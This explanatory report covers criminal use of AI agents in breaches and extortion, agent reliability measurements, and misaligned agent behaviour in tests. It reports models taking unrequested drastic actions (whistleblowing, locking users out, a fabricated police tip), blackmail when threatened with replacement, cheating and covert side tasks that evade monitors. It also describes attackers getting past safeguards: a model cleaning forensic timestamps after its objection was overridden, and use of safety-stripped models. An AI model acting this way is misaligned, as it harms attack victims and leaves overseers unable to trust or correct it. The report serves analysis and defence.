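The sessions and other files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker typically gave short orders such as "recon this" and left Claude to look for weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and copy the data. After each success, Claude wrote a report explaining how it had got in and what the stolen data might be worth. It also wrote a report titled "Goldmine", which ranked the victims by how much money they might yield. The attacker wanted these reports to help him choose whom to extort, but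 they also gave investigators an organised account of his crimes.

The same logs contained clues to his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. An internet provider can often match an IP address to a customer. From this and other evidence, the researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

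The attacker's own mistakes exposed him. He left his records on a machine whose owner could take them, and he used the same agent for crime and for job hunting. Claude edited the résumé as he asked, and the software saved the conversation as designed. Using a stolen installation may have hidden him from Anthropic, which would have seen the developer's account, but the local logs still contained his name.

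He had already entered the 14 companies' systems when he was exposed, but the exposure may have prevented some of the harm he planned next. Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirmed that he had sold the data or stolen money. One of his larger hopes was to get into a bitcoin wallet. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* reports that he copied an encrypted wallet file from a system holding close to 70 bitcoin, then had Claude design a way to split the work of guessing its password among 14 hacked computers.

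The lack of evidence that he profited is only weak evidence that he didn't. He could have sold data in a private chat that the agent never saw, or after the server's owner had copied the folder. The companies also had to repair their systems and find out what he had taken, whether or not he made money.

### The Mexican government breaches

In another case, the records revealed the operation but did not identify the attacker. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The recovered logs contain 1,088 prompts, and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response.

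The Israeli company Gambit Security found the conversations while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the conversations were publicly available. By the time Gambit published its findings in February, the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved. Gambit did not link the attack to any group.

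This attacker told Claude to delete logs and command histories, and Claude objected that someone doing legitimate security testing would need to document the work. The attacker then gave Claude detailed standing instructions. After that, according to Check Point Research, Claude took further steps on a hacked server without prompting, including cleaning up timestamps that might have helped investigators. Meanwhile, strangers could read Claude's conversations with the attacker. The attacker probably left them open by mistake, though Claims Journal does not say how it happened.

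Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) examined files from one of the attacker's servers and found unencrypted copies of government databases as well as the Claude logs. Anyone else who reached those files could have read the stolen records, so the attacker's carelessness helped investigators but also put the victims at further risk.

Two of the supposed victims dispute the account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. An agent's log is imperfect evidence of a breach, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Stolen files are better evidence, and Oasis Security found files from several government bodies, but it does not name the institute or Jalisco among them.

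### BOSSAI and the unwatched models

In November 2026, the security company Acronis disclosed the BOSSAI operation, in which an attacker moved away from the main AI providers. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one person in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations, including banks, universities and emergency services, in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the agents reached the systems or data of about ten of them. In one theft, the agents took records of emergency calls in seven districts of Taipei, with the times and street-level locations of incidents.

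Commercial models helped this attacker build his system but repeatedly refused to carry out the attacks. He turned to models that he could run himself, with their safety training removed, so no provider could monitor that part of the work. The evidence that exposed him was on his own server, which researchers first took for a badly configured development system. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, his typed commands and data from victims. The researchers are highly confident that he lives in Hualien City.

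The Hacker News does not report who left the server exposed. The attacker used AI models to build the infrastructure, so an agent may have misconfigured it, in which case the agent's incompetence would have exposed its user. But the attacker may have made the mistake himself.

He had also told the agents not to bother him, which would have made their errors harder to notice. Acronis blames this degree of autonomy for another lapse, in which the agents skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their instructions. That decision may have protected the base, but it was unrelated to the server's exposure.

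### Discovery during an attack

Most of the other known exposures also came after serious harm. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an open server from which an operator had used Claude Code to help run a mass theft of passwords and keys. The server's logs showed more than 900 successful break-ins. Check Point Research dates the start of the operation to September 2025, about seven months before the report appeared.

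In two later cases, the operators moved faster. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* counts 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days from one exposed server. These operations reached 48 systems before the records leaked. CloudSEK used transcripts from an operator's open home folder to reconstruct a campaign in July 2026. By the end of that month, the operator had already collected the keys to victims' cryptocurrency wallets in combined files.

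Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, report finding an open folder on a server while an agent was still working against the ministry. They warned Thailand's national cybersecurity authorities on July 15, 2026, and received an acknowledgement the same day.

Such warnings are less likely when an attack moves quickly. If an agent can reach 48 systems in 16 days, someone has to find the open server and report it within days to prevent much harm. A later discovery can still prevent further attacks if it leads to an arrest, but investigators have to identify a person first, which they did not manage to do in Mexico.

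### The attackers nobody finds

Researchers can describe only the operations they find, so these cases are not enough to conclude that people who use agents for crime nearly always blunder. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its spring 2026 digest was discovered through an attacker's carelessness or a provider's monitoring, not the victims' own security controls. The later OALABS case is a partial exception, since the owner of a hacked server noticed the intruder.

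Known cases can greatly overstate how often criminals are careless with their agents' records. Suppose criminals run 1,000 operations with agents and are careless with the records in 100 of them. If investigators discover half of the careless operations but only 2% of the careful ones, they would know of 50 careless operations and 18 careful ones. Nearly three quarters of the known cases would involve carelessness, compared with a tenth of all operations. Carelessness would have exposed only 5% of the 1,000 operations.

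If half of all operations were careless, the same calculation would put the share of blunders among known cases at about 96%. The true rate of carelessness would be five times as high, but the share of blunders in the published record would be only slightly higher. Counting blunders in that record is therefore a poor way to estimate how common they are.

The bias is stronger for attacks by AI agents than for attacks in general. A company may discover a break-in without learning that an agent carried it out, because the commands resemble those of a skilled person. Investigators often learn of the agent's involvement because the attacker left its logs exposed. Check Point Research concludes that operations that avoid this lapse, or that use stolen accounts or privately run models, "remain unclassified". Some careful attackers may therefore appear in the statistics as ordinary hackers.

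The same problem affects the logs that Cisco Talos studied. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed those logs online.

Still, the cases show that even skilled attackers can have poor operational security, meaning the precautions an attacker takes to avoid being identified. The operator in Mexico got into nine government agencies, and BOSSAI's creator built an elaborate system of agents, yet both left evidence that a much less capable person would have known to hide.

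### How much of this the agent caused

Criminals exposed their own files long before they had AI agents. OALABS had earlier studied a leaked instruction manual from the Conti ransomware gang. An open server without an agent could also have revealed hacking tools and stolen data. In the recent cases, the agent's records added much more detail, including the attacker's instructions, the sequence of events and sometimes personal information.

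In the OALABS case at least, the human made the mistake and the agent's logs made the consequences worse. The other cases look similar, but investigators have not always established who opened the server. A more accurate agent would have kept the same logs, or perhaps better ones.

A better agent could protect its user from exposure. In the OALABS case, a sensible human accomplice would have told the attacker not to edit his résumé in the middle of a crime. An agent that was competent and cared only about what its user wanted might do the same, or notice that his server was open and close it. By that standard, the agents' silence was a failure, though it helped the public. Better instruction-following would not necessarily change this, because nobody had asked the agents to protect the attacker's anonymity, but better judgement about what he wanted might.

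### What would remove the protection, and what would preserve it

This protection depends on attackers leaving records where others can find them. It would weaken if attackers learned from the published cases and became more careful, or if criminal services sold them agents with precautions built in. Check Point Research describes a phishing service, EvilTokens, that already comes with a model chosen and a way around its safeguards, so buyers need no knowledge of AI. A similar service could help its customers avoid some of the mistakes that exposed these attackers. But it would also hold records of many customers, and a single leak or police raid could expose them all.

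Records held by providers should remain a protection for longer, because an attacker cannot delete them by wiping a computer. They also let a provider act during an attack. In Mexico, however, the attacker had already taken the data by the time Gambit published its findings and the bans became public.

A provider's logs also identify an account, which may not belong to the attacker. Check Point Research found that criminals increasingly steal access keys for AI services, and thinks they do this to make their activity appear to come from the legitimate account holder. Using stolen keys does not always hide an attack from the provider, since Anthropic could still describe the campaign of the politically motivated hacker who used them. A provider might also notice when an account previously used only to design websites is used to break into networks, though it would then have to find out who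 was using the account.

When attackers run models on their own hardware, investigators have to rely on the attacker's own records or on traces left with the victims.

Companies can preserve some of the evidence when an intruder hijacks an agent they use. *Lab Notes* warns that an intruder who takes over a developer's computer can delete or alter the agent's logs there. It recommends sending copies to protected storage and raising an alarm when anyone deletes or changes many logs at once. An attempt to wipe the logs would then give defenders a reason to check the copies.

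## Whether errors disappear as models become more capable

The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign used a model from 2025. Developers have since released several stronger generations, and an attacker choosing an agent in December 2026 can get one that finishes much longer jobs. But it may still make up passwords as often as the 2025 model did, because a model can learn to do harder tasks without becoming reliable at easier ones.

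### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Capability here means whether an agent can do a task at all. Reliability means whether it does the task every time and reports the result truthfully. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of copying the right folder from a company's server, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time. An extortionist who needs only one successful copy could therefore use an agent that is too unreliable for a hospital's nightly backups.

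Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether small changes in conditions worsen its performance, whether its confidence matches its success, and how much damage its failures do. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their tests date from early 2026, before the current top-ranked models came out.

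### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of agents' progress, the 50% time horizon, tracks their capability. The evaluation nonprofit METR gives agents software tasks and rates each by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

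An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of all 27-hour tasks. To find out how short a task must be before the agent almost never fails, one needs to know how quickly its success rate rises as tasks get shorter. METR's standard method assumes a particular curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *k* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success *p* satisfies

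ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* ln(*h* / *t*).

Two points on the curve determine *k*. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These make *k* about 0.8, and extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. The older assumption of a constant chance of failure per minute would give about two minutes at 99%, but it would also put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above METR's estimate.

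Neither 99% figure is a measurement, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust such extrapolations. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR had assumed. Each three-minute piece of a half-hour job may therefore be little more likely to succeed than the whole job, and an attacker who split the job this way would have ten chances to fail instead of one.

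If the success rate of today's best agents fell as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks would correspond to 80% on tasks of about five hours and 99% on tasks of about six minutes. An extortionist who didn't mind failing half the time could let such an agent attack a company overnight, but one who needed near certainty could trust it only with tasks that take a few minutes.

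The same calculation also supports the view that the errors will fade. If the steepness stays the same, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does, so it would grow from six minutes to an hour in about a year.

The speed at which agents' time horizons are growing is better established than the horizons themselves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor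 of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's longest time horizons come from tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. Jobs inside a company are messier, and agents do worse at them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed 79% of the time at checking on training runs but fail 75% of the time at complex programming for inference, the process of running a finished model.

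*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), along with figures from Google. Naam compares the companies' own 80% horizons with estimates that others extrapolated from METR's chart using a general index of AI capability. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

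If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks but reach 80% success only on 12-minute tasks, their reliability falls much more slowly with task length than GPT-5's did on METR's tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, and the ratio for OpenAI's agents is probably more than ten. A large gain at one success threshold can therefore hide a much smaller gain at another.

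Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is the best evidence against the idea that reliability will double every few months, but it covers only four months at one company. As Naam discusses, some of the tasks may also have been impossible, which would hold down the 80% horizon however good the agents became.

An attacker's work includes both kinds of task. Writing an exploit for a known flaw resembles METR's tasks, because a program can test whether the exploit works. Finding the folder that a particular company would pay to keep private is more like ordinary office work.

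*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index.

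An agent that fails an employer's standard can still be useful to a criminal. Epoch would be disappointed by a research report that needs heavy editing, but an extortionist does not need a well-written summary of a company's secrets. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. That bias would be a bigger problem for the extortionist, because an agent that has it is a poor judge of whether it has taken the right files.

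### Guessing and cheating

The late-2026 measurements do not show that the strongest models are the most dependable.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of all those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

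These differences are much larger than the differences in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Opus 5.5 was tied for first on Epoch's capability index in October, with Argon close behind. Yet Opus 5.5 was about 12 times as likely as Argon to guess when it didn't know the answer.

A low rate of guessing can matter more to an attacker than wide knowledge. Suppose one model can correctly answer 70% of an attacker's questions and gives a wrong guess on 59% of the rest, so about 80% of the answers it gives are right. A second model can correctly answer only 50% but gives a wrong guess on just 4% of the rest, so about 96% of its answers are right. An attacker who needs information to be at least 90% reliable could use the second model's answers without checking them, but not the first model's.

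Cheating, such as taking a shortcut the operator did not want, is better evidence of misalignment than guessing, which can come from overconfidence. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

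GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least in one set of tests, but in another it guesses at most of what it doesn't know. An extortionist using it would have little reason to worry that it had knowingly pretended to carry out a theft, but good reason to doubt what it told her about the victim's finances. Fable 5.2 does better work than Astra by Epoch's standards, but cheats five times as often. A single dependability score would not capture both differences.

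Even if an agent rarely cheats, the chance that it cheats at least once grows with the number of jobs. If Gray Swan's rates applied to ordinary work and each job were independent, an attacker who gave 20 jobs to Fable 5.2 would have a 57% chance of being cheated at least once, compared with 15% for Astra. The rates might be lower in practice if the scenarios give an agent more opportunity to cheat than most jobs do.

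The differences between models suggest that much of this behaviour depends on how developers train them, rather than on a limit that all current models share. This makes the protection unstable, because a developer that reduces cheating for honest customers also reduces it for criminals who get past the safeguards. Attackers can also combine models, for instance by having one that rarely guesses check the work of one that rarely cheats.

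People who use open-weight models to avoid a provider's monitoring have to wait longer for improvements. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If reliability follows the same pattern, an error that disappears from the leading models will continue to limit misuse of open-weight models for about another six months.

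### How attackers work around errors

Attackers have also found ways to reduce errors without a better model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described attackers testing agents on deliberately vulnerable systems, apparently to make AI-written exploits more reliable before using them. The North Korean group APT45 used thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. The designers of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses a Gemini model to choose where to tap on the victim's screen, included rules against hallucination in the model's instructions.

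The same report includes an example of an AI error that did not protect anyone. Google found a criminal group with an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google is highly confident that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included a severity score that the model had made up. The score was only a comment for human readers, so the error did not stop the exploit from working.

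The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google thinks it may have prevented the attacks by working with the software's maker to fix the flaw, and the invented score played no part in this.

### Attacks with fewer people in them

Google's later reports cover attacks in which agents did more of the work. In one attack, which Google disclosed in September, a criminal stole thousands of login details in less than six hours and had to build little to do it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Text files prepared in advance gave the agents directions for scanning for targets and collecting passwords.

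The agents changed their internet addresses without supervision, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own systems. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous series of attack steps against real targets.

Two months later, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The software, which Google calls exploit_agent, monitors widely used programs for security patches, compares the code before and after each one, and works out what flaw the patch was meant to fix. It then writes an exploit and runs it against systems whose owners may not yet have installed the patch.

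Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes what was new more narrowly, saying that attackers used AI to turn patches into exploits with no human in the loop. The same server held separate scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites, which a person could have run. People also built the system, chose its models and supplied the access keys. The finding is strong evidence that agents can now get from a patch to an attack unaided, but weaker evidence that they can reliably do everything an intruder does afterwards.

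Data from victims on the server suggests the operator was mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google does not name the group behind the attack. Nobody outside the group knows how many of the agents' exploits failed, but the operator evidently did not need someone to check each one.

Exploiting recently patched flaws suits an unreliable agent because the patch is a strong hint about where to look. Google expects attackers to find it more efficient to direct models at these flaws than to search for unknown ones.

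### Noise and dud exploits

Google's November findings also include two signs of unreliability. Attack frameworks that run without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect for now. Hundreds of supposed exploits also appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on October 21. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

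Attackers choose to accept the noise in exchange for speed, and a fast agent may be gone before anyone investigates. Riley describes a campaign against PaperCut's print-management software in which one break-in led to control of the victim's whole network within minutes. A noisy trail helps investigators after such an attack, but defenders can use it to stop the attack only if they respond just as quickly. An attacker might also make the agent quieter by limiting what it may do, though this would slow it somewhat.

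The dud exploits limit misuse even less than one would expect from their number, because software is easy to copy and one working exploit can serve every attacker who gets hold of it. If 300 exploits appeared and 95% of them failed, attackers would still have 15 that worked. The duds do waste the time of criminals who try them, and of defenders who have to find out which exploits are dangerous.

The PaperCut case also shows how quickly AI can produce working exploits. Attackers had been using two unknown flaws in the software since late August. Security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and its operators are believed to have used language models for their exploits.

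The researchers presumably tested their exploits, while many people who posted PHP exploits may not have bothered. If so, the two cases differ more because of who used AI than because of which model they used.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. AI may explain part of the increase, but the counts do not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people. Better detection would also raise the counts.

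### Counting the attacks

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* has collected 289 published reports of attacks since January 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It classifies AI as having run 25 of the attacks on its own, done much of the work in 67 and assisted a person in the remaining 197.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work, alone or partly supervised | Share |
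|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The number of recorded attacks and the share in which AI did the work may both have increased because agents were becoming reliable enough for criminals to delegate more to them. They may also have increased because security companies had become more interested in AI or better at recognising it. The compilers warn that they count only what people noticed and wrote up.

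The evidence for many entries is limited. The compilers classify 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, while 201 depend on one. That publisher is often a security firm or a model provider, and it may be the only one that has seen the underlying data.

The collection also mixes very different crimes. Many of the cases in which AI only assisted a person involve fake voices or video, such as a call from a cloned voice in a staged kidnapping. These depend little on whether an agent can complete a long task. Because the site counts attacks rather than attempts, its data cannot show whether the agents' failure rate has fallen. Reported attacks would increase if agents failed less often, but also if criminals used the same agents more.

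### Work with slow feedback

All of Google's main cases involve work that software can check within seconds. Progress has been slower where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

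The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score millions of attempts, but is harder to apply when success is difficult to define or takes months to confirm. If this explanation is right, errors should persist longest on tasks where attackers are also slowest to notice them.

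METR has nonetheless found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models can also succeed at some long tasks in which mistakes are irreversible. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. A player who dies has to start again, so one bad decision can ruin an hour of play. But the game's rules are fixed and a model can play it thousands of times, unlike an intruder who gets only one chance at an unfamiliar network.

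Feedback is especially slow in laboratory work. A beginner may not discover a mistake for days, and a model giving advice has no view of what the beginner's hands are doing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help with such work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that made up a longer procedure. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

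Four of the people with models (about 5.2%) completed the core of the procedure, compared with five of those without (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

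The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It cannot rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It also does not establish that the models' errors were the obstacle. Someone with perfect written instructions may still lack the manual skill to follow them, and a more reliable model would do little to fix that.

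The models in the trial were also from about the same generation as GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of just over two hours on METR's software tasks. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. It is unclear how much of that progress would carry over to a beginner's laboratory work, since most of it came from work that a computer could check automatically.

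## What misaligned agents do for malicious users

A more capable agent helps an extortionist only if it still works for her. An agent with its own aims could betray her, for instance by warning the company she is trying to extort. It could also serve her, either because its aims don't conflict with hers or because whatever made it misaligned also made it more willing to do harm. Or it could harm people she never told it to attack. Tests have found signs of all three behaviors, but only betrayal would do much to protect the public.

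### Agents that report wrongdoing

The best-known example of betrayal comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. In one test, the model managed information for a simulated drug company. While answering a simulated user's simple question, it found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector general, and copied in a financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica.

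The model's instructions were to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. Under similar prompts, it also sometimes locked users out of their systems. Anthropic searched 414 audit transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Opus 4, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. These counts include actions other than reporting and depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose to run.

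Models from other companies do the same. The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, which gives models evidence of misconduct at a fictional healthcare company and counts how often they contact the authorities or the press. Willison (2025), in *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM*, cites a government contact rate of 77.8% in a version that told the model to act boldly and gave it email and logs. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that Grok 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80% of runs, while o4-mini, Grok 3 mini and Qwen 3 32B were among the least likely to report anything.

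In October 2025, Anthropic investigated what triggers whistleblowing by models. It gave seven models routine work at fictional organisations, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Another model scored each run for whistleblowing from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25. Removing the encouragement to act independently generally lowered the scores most, to under 0.05 for GPT-5. The models also reported less when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

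SnitchBench has only four scenarios, while *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has 330, set in companies, schools and police forces. Each gives the agent ten documents, half of them irrelevant, and a contact list that includes regulators and journalists. In one scenario, a manufacturer's home batteries have caught fire and burned people, and a manager asks a chatbot to reword a notice without "fire", "hazard" or "recall". Six of the ten models tested reported users' behaviour to someone else without being told to. Several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in at least 3 to 30% of cases.

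These rates are much lower than SnitchBench's, probably in part because nobody told the models to be bold and many of the scenarios involve minor matters, such as wasting time at work. More realistic scenarios also seem to lower the rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote its test scenarios to look more like real use, and several models then took less unprompted initiative. According to the paper, this is probably because the evidence had become harder to notice among ordinary material, so some models missed or ignored it.

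### What a criminal would do differently

In most of these tests, the agent has an innocent job and discovers someone else's wrongdoing. The extortionist's agent gets its orders from the wrongdoer herself. She won't tell it to follow its conscience, and she can leave out the email tool and the list of regulators. An agent that can break into a company's network could presumably find another way to contact the company, but it would have to look for one.

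She can also lie about the job. If the agent accepts that the company hired her to test its security, it sees no wrongdoing to report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

One result in the study by Jeong and colleagues suggests that controlling an agent's instructions does not fully protect the operator. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's instructions revealed that the organisation deploying it was spying on employees, it sometimes reported the organisation instead of the employees, in several cases by emailing outside regulators. A criminal who described her plans too frankly could conceivably be reported too.

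The agents in the Mexican government breaches and the BOSSAI operation objected to some orders and refused others, but the published reconstructions do not describe any of them contacting a victim or the police.

An agent could betray its operator more quietly by accepting the job and then sabotaging it. The models of early 2025 were bad at such secrecy. Anthropic gave Opus 4 a main task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without alerting a monitoring model. Opus 4 succeeded 19% of the time when the monitor couldn't read its reasoning, and never when the monitor could. In one run, it was supposed to leak a single access key, but it emailed five, all unencrypted.

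Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. A model with that skill could sabotage a crime in ways the criminal would struggle to notice, but there is little sign that models do this unprompted. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found no sandbagging or long-running strategic deception.

Anthropic acknowledges that its behavioural audit does not examine subtle changes in a model's conduct after a jailbreak. Criminals who use a commercial model will often have had to jailbreak it, so it remains largely untested whether the model then works as hard for them as it would for other users.

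### Accusing the innocent

An agent that reports criminals will also report some people who have done nothing wrong. In its October 2025 tests, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to expose a company for supposed misconduct that plainly hurt nobody, such as releasing clean water into the sea or adding sugar to its candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than consistently trying to prevent harm. It also warns that current systems often have incomplete information about a situation and misinterpret the information they have.

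None of these tests measures how often agents falsely accuse people in ordinary use, but even a low rate could make most reports false. Suppose one operator in 1,000 is malicious, and an agent reports 30% of malicious operators and 1% of innocent ones. Among a million operators, it would report 300 malicious ones and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 97% of its reports would be false.

In general, if a fraction *m* of operators are malicious, and the agent reports a fraction *r* of them and a fraction *f* of the innocent, most of its reports are correct only if

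*mr* > (1 − *m*)*f*.

With the same *m* and *r*, the agent could report no more than about one in 3,330 innocent operators. A model that mistakes sugar in candy for wrongdoing seems unlikely to stay under that limit, though its error rate would depend on how often ordinary work looks suspicious.

False reports also make true ones less useful, because the police have to sort through both. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (October 2026) relayed an AFP report that a Claude model had submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police. The model had instructions not to log in to sites, create accounts or enter personal data. It was not reporting its operator, but invented tips from AI give police a reason to distrust later ones, even one that names a real extortionist.

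Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that a machine should be able to report wrongdoing only within a system that checks its claims and guards against false reports. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot, and a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke from a teenager's room. The law has not yet settled what either device should do. They favour very strong privacy protection in the home, which would leave some crimes unreported.

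### Betrayal unrelated to the crime

An agent can also act against its operator for reasons unrelated to protecting others. In another 2025 test, evaluators made Opus 4 choose between being replaced and doing wrong, and it used blackmail about four times in five. According to Notebookcheck, the model normally preferred polite appeals to management, and blackmailed only when the evaluators had removed such options.

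An agent that blackmails its user does so in response to a threat to itself, such as a plan to replace it. An honest employer who planned to replace the agent would therefore run the same risk as an extortionist who did, and a criminal who kept the agent running would not face that risk.

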